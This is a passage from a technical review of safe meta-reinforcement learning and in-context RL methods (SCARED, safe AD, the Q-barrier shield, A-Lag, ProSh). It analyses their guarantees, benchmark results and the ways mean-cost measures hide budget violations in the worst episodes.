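where $A_C^{\max}$ is the largest cost advantage, $R$ measures how much the tasks differ and $\alpha$ is a constant. At $\gamma=0.99$ the first factor is 39,600. Unless the tasks are almost identical, $\epsilon$ is likely to be larger than the whole budget, and then no policy can meet the reduced budget.

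A more basic problem is that the formula needs the advantages on the new task. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, point out that SafeMeta's guarantee assumes the test task is known. For example, a robot in a new building can't calculate the cost advantage of a corridor it has never used.

Ni and Kamgarpour remove this assumption. In simulation, their algorithm collects near-optimal policies for a range of tasks, plus one safe policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a margin $\xi$ on all of them. On the new task, it starts from the safe policy and gradually mixes in the others. With high probability, every mixture it runs has an expected cost within the limit. The delivery robot would start with plan B in every building, provided that B complies in all of them.

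They also prove a matching lower bound on how much experience this takes. The upper bound in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\xi^2\,\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^5}$$

times a measure of the complexity of the task distribution, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of return. With $\gamma=0.99$ and both $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to 1, on a scale where returns can reach 100, the expression is ten billion. In a gridworld, the algorithm learned faster than methods without meta-training and than one other constrained meta-learning method, and it explored safely.

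*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) criticises methods that adapt by changing a policy's parameters. It proposes learning safe behaviour as a function of the information the agent has about its task, which is similar to in-context learning.

### Five environments with hidden costs

Moeini and colleagues introduced five test environments. In SafeDarkRoom, the agent moves on a 9×9 grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles, and sees only its own position. It starts in the centre and has 50 episodes of up to 30 steps. Stepping on an obstacle incurs a cost of 1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Two navigation tasks are continuous versions of this problem for simulated robots called Point and Car, which cannot sense goals or obstacles at a distance. In the other two environments, the simulated running robots HalfCheetah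 and Ant incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit they cannot observe.

In the first three environments, goals and obstacles are mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edge during testing. The probability of placing one at distance $\ell$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-0.5\ell}$ in training and $e^{0.5\ell}$ in testing. On the 9×9 grid, this puts about 30% of training goals and 77% of test goals at least 3.6 cells from the centre.

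Many earlier studies only held out some goal positions at random. In the paper's example, an agent trained on the black squares of a chessboard can reach a white square by interpolating between policies it has learned. Moving the goals outward is a harder test. Moeini and colleagues prove that the overlap between the training and test distributions approaches zero as the coefficient in the exponent goes to infinity. They used a coefficient of 0.5, which gives a total variation distance of just under 0.5 between the two distributions of a single goal, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The test layouts are therefore unusual but not completely unfamiliar. The speed-limit tasks are easier because the test limits are new values within the training range.

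### How well the agents stayed within budget

SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments. Safe AD was competitive in SafeDarkRoom but adapted more slowly. Its return improved in the navigation tasks but its cost did not fall, and on Ant its return fell while its cost rose. Penalised MAML did badly everywhere. SafeMeta achieved high returns in the speed-limit tasks but did not reduce its violations, even though it could update its weights.

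The original paper presents these results as curves, but Kwon and colleagues retested SCARED and report numbers in their Q-barrier paper. The Point costs exclude the first two episodes, and the Car costs exclude the first episode.

| Environment | Range of budgets | Mean budget | Mean return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 1–15 | 8 | 0.62 | 1.66 |
| Point | 10–50 | 30 | Not given | 4.0 |
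| Car | 10–50 | 30 | About 0.9 by episode 7 | 2.95 |
| HalfCheetah | 0–5 | 2.5 | 252.75 | 1.84 |
| Ant | 0–5 | 2.5 | 247.8 | 1.34 |

SCARED used 10% to 21% of the average budget in the first three environments and more than half in the other two. But a low mean cost doesn't show that each deployment stayed within its own budget. If SCARED's cost in HalfCheetah were 1.84 at every budget between 0 and 5, it would be over budget in 37% of deployments. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) make the same general criticism of earlier evaluations, including their own, in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*.

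Moeini and colleagues also tested each budget separately. SCARED's return increased with the budget in every environment, and its highest episode cost followed the budget closely. They report that nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. However, the plotted cost is the highest episode cost in each deployment, averaged over tasks, so some tasks may have exceeded the budget even when the average was close to it.

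None of the other methods responded to the budget in this way. In SafeDarkRoom, safe AD's return fell as the budget rose, even though its target return rose too. The methods that update weights behaved much the same at every budget. In the later HalfCheetah tests, SafeMeta's average cost was about 6 with a budget of 1. This does not contradict its theorem, which assumes information that was not available in these tests.

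SCARED was too cautious at tight budgets. With a budget near 1 in SafeDarkRoom, its total return was under 10 out of a possible 50, so it reached the goal in fewer than one episode in five. Finding a hidden goal on so small a budget is difficult, because an eight-step walk from the centre to a corner would hit about 2.5 of the 25 obstacles if they were spread evenly. An agent can comply with any budget by staying where it is, and a large penalty on cost encourages this.

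### How fair the comparison with distillation was

SCARED outperformed Safe AD on SafeDarkRoom with less experience and a smaller network. It trained on about 1 million steps and had about 6 million weights, while Safe AD used about 4 million steps, including those for generating its learning histories, and had 25 million weights.

It did have a much wider variety of tasks. A full SafeDarkRoom history is 50 episodes of 30 steps, so a million steps cover at least 660 histories, each with a newly sampled layout. According to the distillation paper by Kwon and colleagues, the original safe AD trained on only eight tasks per environment. It had a negative return in every episode on HalfCheetah and Ant, and reached the goal in only about 5% of Car episodes. On HalfCheetah it never incurred a cost, so it was safe but failed at the task. These failures may be due to the small number of tasks and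 how the team collected the histories, so they are not strong evidence against distillation itself.

SCARED did better with a longer history. Its standard length of 1,500 steps covers all 50 SafeDarkRoom episodes, whereas 150 steps cover only the last five full episodes, so the agent would lose track of obstacles it had found earlier. Safe AD did better with shorter histories, which Moeini and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning long-term effects from a fixed dataset.

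### One unchanging task per deployment

In all these experiments, the agent faces new hazards or a new speed limit, which stay the same throughout a deployment. The experiments therefore test adaptation to unknown costs, but not to costs that change during a deployment.

The difference matters because SCARED's training histories also contain only one task each. Within each history, obstacles stay in the same cells from one episode to the next and no new ones appear, so nothing in training teaches the network that old observations can become outdated. Suppose the delivery robot has used the same corridor safely for 30 mornings when builders block it with equipment. Its history then contains 30 safe trips and one collision, a combination that never occurred in training, so we can't predict whether it will avoid the corridor the next morning.

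An owner who knows about the change can clear the history to remove the outdated evidence, but the robot then has to explore the whole building again, including the parts that have not changed. Training on histories in which hazards move midway might teach the network when to discount its earlier experience, but none of these experiments included such training.

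## Correcting a frozen policy during deployment

SCARED and safe AD both receive the remaining budget as an input, but their response to it depends on what they learned in pretraining. If a network learned to respond badly, nothing stops it from choosing an action that will probably exceed the budget. Two additions from 2026 correct the policy's action probabilities during deployment without changing its weights. The latent Q-barrier shield compares the remaining budget with the predicted future cost of each action. A-Lag penalises actions with a high predicted immediate cost and adjusts the penalty after each episode based on that episode's actual cost.

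### How the Q-barrier shield reweights actions

The shield of Kwon and colleagues works on a latent state $Z$, a short description that an encoder network computes from the interaction history and the current state. Four more networks, called critics, each estimate the cost still to come after an action $a$. The shield uses the highest of the four estimates, $\hat Q^+(Z,a)$, so that one critic's underestimate cannot make a dangerous action look safe. The difference between the remaining budget $B$ and this estimate is the action's *margin*. If the policy gives the action probability $\pi(a)$, the shield changes it to

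$$\pi_{\text{soft}}(a)\ \propto\ \pi(a)\,\exp\!\big(-\max\{0,\ \hat Q^+(Z,a)-B\}\big).$$

Suppose the delivery robot has 3 units of budget left and two equally likely actions, with predicted costs of 2 and 5. The first action fits the budget and keeps its weight. The second would exceed the budget by 2, so the shield multiplies its weight by $e^{-2}\approx0.135$, and its probability falls from 50% to about 12%. With 5 units left, the shield would change nothing. With 1 unit left, both actions would exceed the budget, and the second action's probability would fall to about 5%, but the robot would still have to take one of them.

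A robot with continuous controls has infinitely many actions, so the shield samples eight from the policy and reweights those. Kwon and colleagues also tried a hard version that removes every action with a negative margin and, if none remains, uses the action with the lowest predicted cost. The two versions performed similarly in most environments. Kwon and colleagues prefer the soft version because, under a hard rule, a small error in a critic can switch an action between allowed and forbidden.

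The program they tested is more lenient than the formula. It multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 in the grid world and the speed-limit tasks, and by 1.5 in the navigation tasks. In the example, the 3 units would count as 3.75 or 4.5, and the second action would keep a probability of 22% or 38%. (The program also rescales costs, which this calculation ignores.)

### A theorem about one step

The theorem bounds how much margin the agent can lose in one step. Let $b_t(a_t)$ be the margin of the action the agent takes at step $t$, and $b_{t+1}$ the largest margin among the actions it considers at the next step. Then

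$$b_{t+1}\ \ge\ b_t(a_t)-\Delta_t-L_Q\,\varepsilon .$$

$\Delta_t$ is the critics' error, the amount by which the step's actual cost plus the lowest predicted cost after it exceeds the original prediction. The last term covers errors in a learned model that predicts the next latent state. In that term, $\varepsilon$ is the largest such error, and $L_Q$ is how sharply the cost estimates can change with the latent state. The shield chooses actions without this model, which is used only to train the encoder and analyse the method.

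Suppose the robot has 3 units left and takes the action with a predicted cost of 2, so its margin is 1. If the step costs 1 and the cheapest next action has a predicted cost of 1.2, the original prediction was 0.2 too low. The new margin is $2-1.2=0.8$, which is the old margin minus the error.

This makes the theorem nearly true by definition. If the step had cost 10 instead of 1, the critics' error would have been 9.2 and the margin would have dropped to −8.2, but the inequality would still hold. Critics that are right on average have the same problem. If one of the shortcuts from the CAPS example has an expected cost of 2 but actually costs 4, a critic that predicts the expected cost correctly still has an error of 2.

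Kwon and colleagues also add up the steps of an episode. If at least one action fits the budget $d$ at the start, then

$$\text{episode cost}-d\ \le\ \sum_t\big(\text{selection gap}_t+\Delta_t+L_Q\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The *selection gap* is the predicted cost of the chosen action minus the lowest predicted cost among the available actions. It is positive whenever the agent uses some of its budget to earn more reward, as the budget is meant to allow. The errors also accumulate, so an average error of 0.05 per step adds up to 10 over the 200 steps of a speed-limit episode, where budgets range from 0 to 5. The bound is correct, but nobody knows its terms in advance, and the soft shield can always choose an action with a negative margin. Kwon and colleagues state that their analysis does not certify the safety of the whole process.

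They also found that a discounted version of the critics' condition failed on about 10% of steps in the two navigation tasks and on Ant, 28% in SafeDarkRoom and 30% on HalfCheetah. Using the highest of the four estimates instead of the average did not always help. On Point and HalfCheetah, the condition then failed slightly more often, presumably because taking the highest estimate also raises the predicted cost of the next step.

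### What a guarantee for a whole episode needs

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) also uses a learned cost critic, but its shield carries a budget over from step to step. Suppose 3 units remain and two equally likely actions have predicted costs of 2 and 5, for an average of 3.5. ProSh mixes in more of the lower-cost action until the average is 3, which leaves the other action a probability of one third. The agent then continues with a budget of 5 if it draws the higher-cost action and 2 if it draws the lower-cost one. Weighted by their probabilities, these budgets average 3, the same as before the draw. The expected cost of the episode can exceed the budget only by an amount that depends on the critic's accuracy.

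The Q-barrier shield doesn't enforce such a balance. If the predicted costs were 3 and 4, it would still choose the second action 27% of the time, for an average predicted cost of 3.27. But ProSh's guarantee covers only the average cost, and in the example a third of episodes would cost 5.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* bounds the actual cost of each episode instead, using hard per-step limits like those of LILAC+. Like the LILAC+ guarantee, its proof fails if no action satisfies the current limit.

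### Results against SCARED

Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on the five SCARED benchmarks, with 100 test tasks in each. The table shows the change from SCARED to the shielded policy. As in the earlier SCARED results, the mean costs for Point and Car exclude the first episode or two. The last two columns come from a separate test that averages over all episodes and budgets.

| Environment | Mean return | Mean cost | Total return, all budgets | Mean cost, all budgets |
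|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 → 0.90 | 1.66 → 0.87 | +54% | −44% |
| Point | Not given | 4.0 → 2.99 | +36% | −2% |
| Car | Not given | 2.95 → 2.37 | +10% | −1% |
| HalfCheetah | 252.75 → 154.26 | 1.84 → 0.35 | −39% | −81% |
| Ant | 247.8 → 324.36 | 1.34 → 0.34 | +31% | −74% |

Returns were higher and costs much lower in SafeDarkRoom and Ant. (A later table gives the SafeDarkRoom cost as 0.92.) The gain is largest at tight budgets. With a budget near 1 in SafeDarkRoom, the shielded agent kept its average cost within the budget and earned a total return of over 40 out of 50, compared with under 10 for SCARED.

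In the navigation tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs than SCARED at first and lower costs later. Its costs were 25% and 20% lower when the early episodes were left out, but almost the same as SCARED's over all episodes and budgets. The early episodes matter for safety because the agent knows least about its surroundings then. The shield's main benefit in these tasks was more reward for about the same cost.

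On HalfCheetah, the shield cut cost by 81% and return by 39%. Its critics were probably too pessimistic in this task. In 22% of the decisions made with budget left, the agent took an action that the critics predicted would exceed even a budget inflated by a quarter. Yet the actual mean cost was 0.35, against an average budget of 2.5. In about a fifth of decisions, none of the sampled actions passed the check, and sampling 16 actions instead of one barely changed this. HalfCheetah also had the largest errors in predicting the next latent state, and Kwon and colleagues suggest that these errors caused the excessive caution.

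The shield helps least when an owner wants no harm at all, because it failed mainly at budgets near zero, where average costs exceeded the limit. Kwon and colleagues explain that even a small error in a critic is as large as the whole budget in these cases. The soft penalty may also contribute, because it depends on the absolute size of the overspend. With no budget left, an action with a predicted cost of 0.1 keeps 90% of its weight, and the costs of many such actions can add up over an episode.

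### How much of the gain comes from the shield

These results don't show the effect of adding the shield to an existing SCARED policy. The encoder and critics train together with the policy, and in SafeDarkRoom the shield is also active while the agent collects its training data. The shielded agent therefore has a different network from the SCARED agent in the comparison.

Kwon and colleagues separated some of these effects in SafeDarkRoom. Without the shield, training the encoder to predict the environment raised the return from 0.63 to 0.81 but also raised the cost from 1.66 to 2.00. Using the shield without this training gave a return of 0.77 and a cost of 1.75. Using both gave a return of 0.90 and a cost of 0.92. So the encoder training accounts for much of the higher return, while the lower cost required both changes.

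They also compared the shield with a rule that penalises all predicted cost, however much budget is left. At the standard penalty strength, the shield earned 0.77 at a cost of 1.75, and the simpler rule earned 0.63 at 1.83. Results were mixed at stronger penalties. The shield has the advantage of not penalising actions that fit within the remaining budget, so a generous budget can still lead to bolder behaviour.

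The navigation policies also performed worse when deployed for longer than the roughly 20 episodes in their training histories. When Kwon and colleagues ran them for 100 episodes, the return on Point fell from 0.64 in episode 20 to 0.34 in episode 100, and the cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5. On Car, the return had already fallen from 0.91 to 0.04 by episode 50. Longer inputs did not cause the decline, because the network never received more than the last 1,500 steps, the same length as in training. If the budgets were the usual 10 to 50, most of them would still have been above the costs on Point, so a shield that checks only the budget would rarely have intervened.

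### A teacher that searches and then exploits

A-Lag builds on safe AD, which originally used PPO-Lagrangian histories. Those histories don't show how to search for a hidden goal at low safety cost or how to act when little budget remains, so Kwon and colleagues replaced PPO-Lagrangian with a hand-designed teacher in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*.

The teacher knows only what the student will know at that point, so it has to find the goal or speed limit for itself. It works in two phases. In the grid world, it searches by trying moves it has not tried before, with probability

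$$0.1+0.9\,\frac{B}{B_{\max}},$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget and $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget in that environment, here 15. Otherwise it waits, though never more than twice in a row. With the full 15 units it always tries something new, and with 3 units left it does so 28% of the time. It never repeats a move that has incurred a cost. Once it finds the goal, it takes the shortest known path without any observed cost.

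In the speed-limit tasks, the teacher runs a little faster every 25 steps as long as the budget allows another attempt. The first cost shows that it has passed the hidden limit. From then on, it runs at the fastest speed whose known cost fits the remaining budget, and sometimes uses a little of the budget to locate the limit more precisely. In the navigation tasks, a route planner drives to unexplored places and, after the first reward, to the estimated position of the goal. Once more than half the budget is used, the planner avoids known hazards much more strictly.

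Kwon and colleagues recorded a strong version of the teacher and a weak one that earned about half as much after finding its target. Even the strong version exceeded its budget in 5% to 13% of episodes, and the weak one in up to 33%. The student learns to imitate both, so some of its training examples show an agent exceeding its budget.

### Varying the budget in the training data

Each training history uses one budget, which resets at the start of every episode. In the *dynamic-budget* data, Kwon and colleagues drew this budget at random from the whole range. In the *fixed-budget* data, they always used the maximum, so small remaining budgets appeared only after the teacher had incurred costs. Both datasets include the remaining budget as an input to the student, which removes the mismatch between training and deployment in the original safe AD.

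The variety of the data was measured by dividing all combinations of target return and remaining budget into 400 cells. In the grid world, the dynamic data covered all 400 cells and the fixed data covered 179. In every environment, the dynamic data were also spread more evenly across the cells.

More varied data helped most in the grid world, where safe AD's return rose by 0.17, its mean cost fell by about 0.8, and the share of episodes that exceeded the budget fell by 8.5 percentage points. In the two navigation tasks, the return nearly doubled, but safe AD's cost also rose in both. The comparison slightly favors the more varied data, because the tests used budgets from the whole range and the fixed-budget models had trained only on the largest.

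The new safe AD, trained on the dynamic data, also achieved mean returns of 207 on HalfCheetah and 351 on Ant, where the original had failed. The better teacher is a likely reason, but the two versions also differed in their training tasks and settings. The teacher requires different search rules and experts for each kind of environment, so the student can learn to adapt to a task only if someone already understands that task well.

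### A price on the next step's cost

A-Lag stands for action-level Lagrangian. It adds a small output layer, the *cost head*, that predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action. The training of this layer doesn't affect the rest of the network. During deployment, A-Lag changes the action probabilities to

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\ \propto\ \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\,\hat c(a)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Take two equally likely actions with predicted immediate costs of 0 and 1, in the scaled units of the cost head. The costly action has a probability of 50% when $\lambda=0$, 27% when $\lambda=1$ and 12% when $\lambda=2$.

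The multiplier starts at zero and stays constant within each episode. After episode $k$, with cost $C_k$ and budget $d$, it becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\alpha\,\frac{C_k-d}{B_{\max}},$$

except that it cannot fall below zero or rise above a maximum $\lambda_{\max}$. Kwon and colleagues set this maximum for each environment in advance, using training tasks, and use the same number for the step size $\alpha$. In the grid world, $\lambda_{\max}=1$ and $B_{\max}=15$. If the budget is 3 and the first episode costs 9, the multiplier rises to 0.4, and the probability of the costly action in the example falls from 50% to 40%. If the next two episodes cost nothing, the multiplier falls to 0.2 and then back to 0.

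Those three episodes have an average cost of 3, exactly the budget, and after them A-Lag is no more cautious than at the start. Low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, as they do with an ordinary multiplier in training. A-Lag also applies no correction in the first episode, so it can respond to excess cost only after it has first occurred.

### What raising the multiplier guarantees

Kwon and colleagues prove that a higher multiplier never raises the average predicted cost of the next action:

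$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat c\,]=-\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat c)\ \le\ 0 .$$

In the two-action example, the average predicted cost falls from 0.5 to 0.27 as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. If both actions have the same predicted cost, the variance is zero and the multiplier has no effect.

The result holds for a fixed history and concerns only the predicted cost of one step. When the delivery robot turns towards a crowded hall, the turn itself has zero cost, so A-Lag doesn't penalise it, although it may lead to collisions ten steps later. The Q-barrier shield's critics estimate all the cost still to come, so they can in principle detect this danger. Different actions also lead to different situations, so a lower predicted cost at every step can still result in a higher total cost for the episode. Kwon and colleagues state both limits and do not claim that A-Lag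 stays within the budget.

This happened on Ant, where the adaptive multiplier raised the mean cost to 4.08, from 3.54 for the same network with $\lambda$ held at zero. It lowered the mean cost in the other four environments, most clearly on CarGoal, from 14.3 to 11.8.

### A-Lag against safe AD

The main comparison used the new safe AD, trained on the same dynamic-budget data. The final return is the average over the last three episodes, and the other measures cover all episodes. In each pair of figures, safe AD comes first and A-Lag second.

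| Environment | Final return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894 / 0.832 | 3.85 / 3.45 | 22.9% / 18.0% | 0.60 / 0.39 |
| PointGoal | 0.173 / 0.164 | 10.04 / 9.69 | 13.9% / 13.7% | 4.20 / 3.88 |
| CarGoal | 0.489 / 0.461 | 14.77 / 11.80 | 20.7% / 16.4% | 5.84 / 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 / 218.5 | 3.70 / 3.59 | 12.3% / 15.8% | 2.46 / 1.99 |
| Ant | 350.9 / 286.4 | 5.55 / 4.08 | 35.6% / 18.4% | 2.17 / 2.23 |

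A-Lag had a lower mean cost in all five environments but also a lower return in four. It was not better on both return and violation rate in any environment, so it mostly trades reward for safety. The cost differences on PointGoal and HalfCheetah are small enough that they could be due to the choice of test tasks.

Some of the other differences don't come from the multiplier. With $\lambda$ held at zero, A-Lag's policy has the same training objective as safe AD's, so any difference between the two is variation between training runs. On Ant with $\lambda$ at zero, A-Lag's mean cost was 3.54, compared with 5.55 for safe AD, and its return was 62 lower. These differences account for almost all of the change in return on Ant and more than all of the reduction in cost. It is fairer to compare the same network with and without the multiplier. In that comparison, the multiplier lowered the violation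 rate in all five environments, although on PointGoal only from 13.9% to 13.7%.

The results also depend on the training data. Kwon and colleagues trained more models on half as many histories, using five different shares of histories from the strong teacher. A-Lag had a lower mean cost than safe AD in 16 of the 25 combinations of environment and share, but on Ant with only the weak teacher, A-Lag's mean cost was 19 and safe AD's was 6. The teacher's quality often mattered more than the multiplier. On HalfCheetah, safe AD's return rose from 166 with only the weak teacher to 463 with only the strong one.

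Kwon and colleagues did not compare A-Lag with SCARED or the Q-barrier shield, because those two methods train by interacting with environments, while A-Lag learns from recorded histories. The published results are not directly comparable either, because the A-Lag study used a DarkRoom about twice the size of the SCARED benchmark's, with twice as many obstacles, and budgets of up to 15 instead of 5 in the speed-limit tasks. The study did include a version of the Constrained Decision Transformer, which almost never found the goal in DarkRoom and had far higher costs on HalfCheetah and Ant. That version received the target return and budget as a prefix to its input instead of at every step, so the original method may perform better.

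### Three measures of safety

On Ant, A-Lag exceeded the budget about half as often as safe AD, in 18.4% of episodes instead of 35.6%, yet both had an excess cost of about 2.2. The two measures differ because

$$\text{excess cost}=\text{violation rate}\times\text{average overshoot when over budget}.$$

On Ant, A-Lag's multiplier made overshoots rarer than with safe AD but larger, averaging about 12 units over budget instead of 6. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag went over budget more often than safe AD, but by about 13 units each time instead of 20.

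Which policy is safer depends on the kind of harm. If a hospital withdraws the robot's permit after any breach, the violation rate is the better measure. If each extra unit of cost means another repair bill, excess cost is the better measure, and the two methods are about equal on it in Ant.

The mean cost doesn't show how often a policy exceeds its budget or by how much. On PointGoal, where budgets ranged from 10 to 50, A-Lag's mean cost was 9.69, below even the smallest budget. Yet 13.7% of its episodes were over budget, by about 28 units on average. Three hypothetical policies with a budget of 25 show how misleading the mean can be.

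| Costs in 100 episodes | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost | Mean of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cost 0, 10 cost 100 | 10 | 10% | 7.5 | 100 |
| 50 cost 0, 50 cost 40 | 20 | 50% | 7.5 | 40 |
| All cost 24 | 24 | 0% | 0 | 24 |

The only policy that always complies has the highest mean cost. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use the example in the first row to criticise the standard constraint on expected cost. They measure the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which differs between the first two policies even though their excess costs are equal.

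Tetteh and Fleming tested five established algorithms, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, on navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. Each agent was tested on the same task it had trained on. The average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also had a mean cost above the budget, so they would have failed an ordinary evaluation of mean cost. CPO would have passed on one task, where its mean cost was 19 but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. In a further experiment, a policy on a pushing task had a mean cost of 20 and an average of 204 in the worst tenth.

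The Q-barrier shield may also have gone over budget in some episodes. Its published costs are averages, so a mean of 0.87 in SafeDarkRoom, where the smallest budget is 1, doesn't show how often this happened or by how much.

High-cost episodes can be hard to prevent even when a better measure reveals them. On a navigation task with many hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including ones aimed directly at the worst episodes. As they tightened the constraints, the return fell to almost nothing, while the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above 130, more than five times the budget. In simulated running tasks, several methods kept even the worst tenth within budget and still earned high returns. Policies could often produce episodes that were both safe and rewarding in the running tasks but rarely could in navigation, and Tetteh and Fleming suggest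 that this explains the difference.
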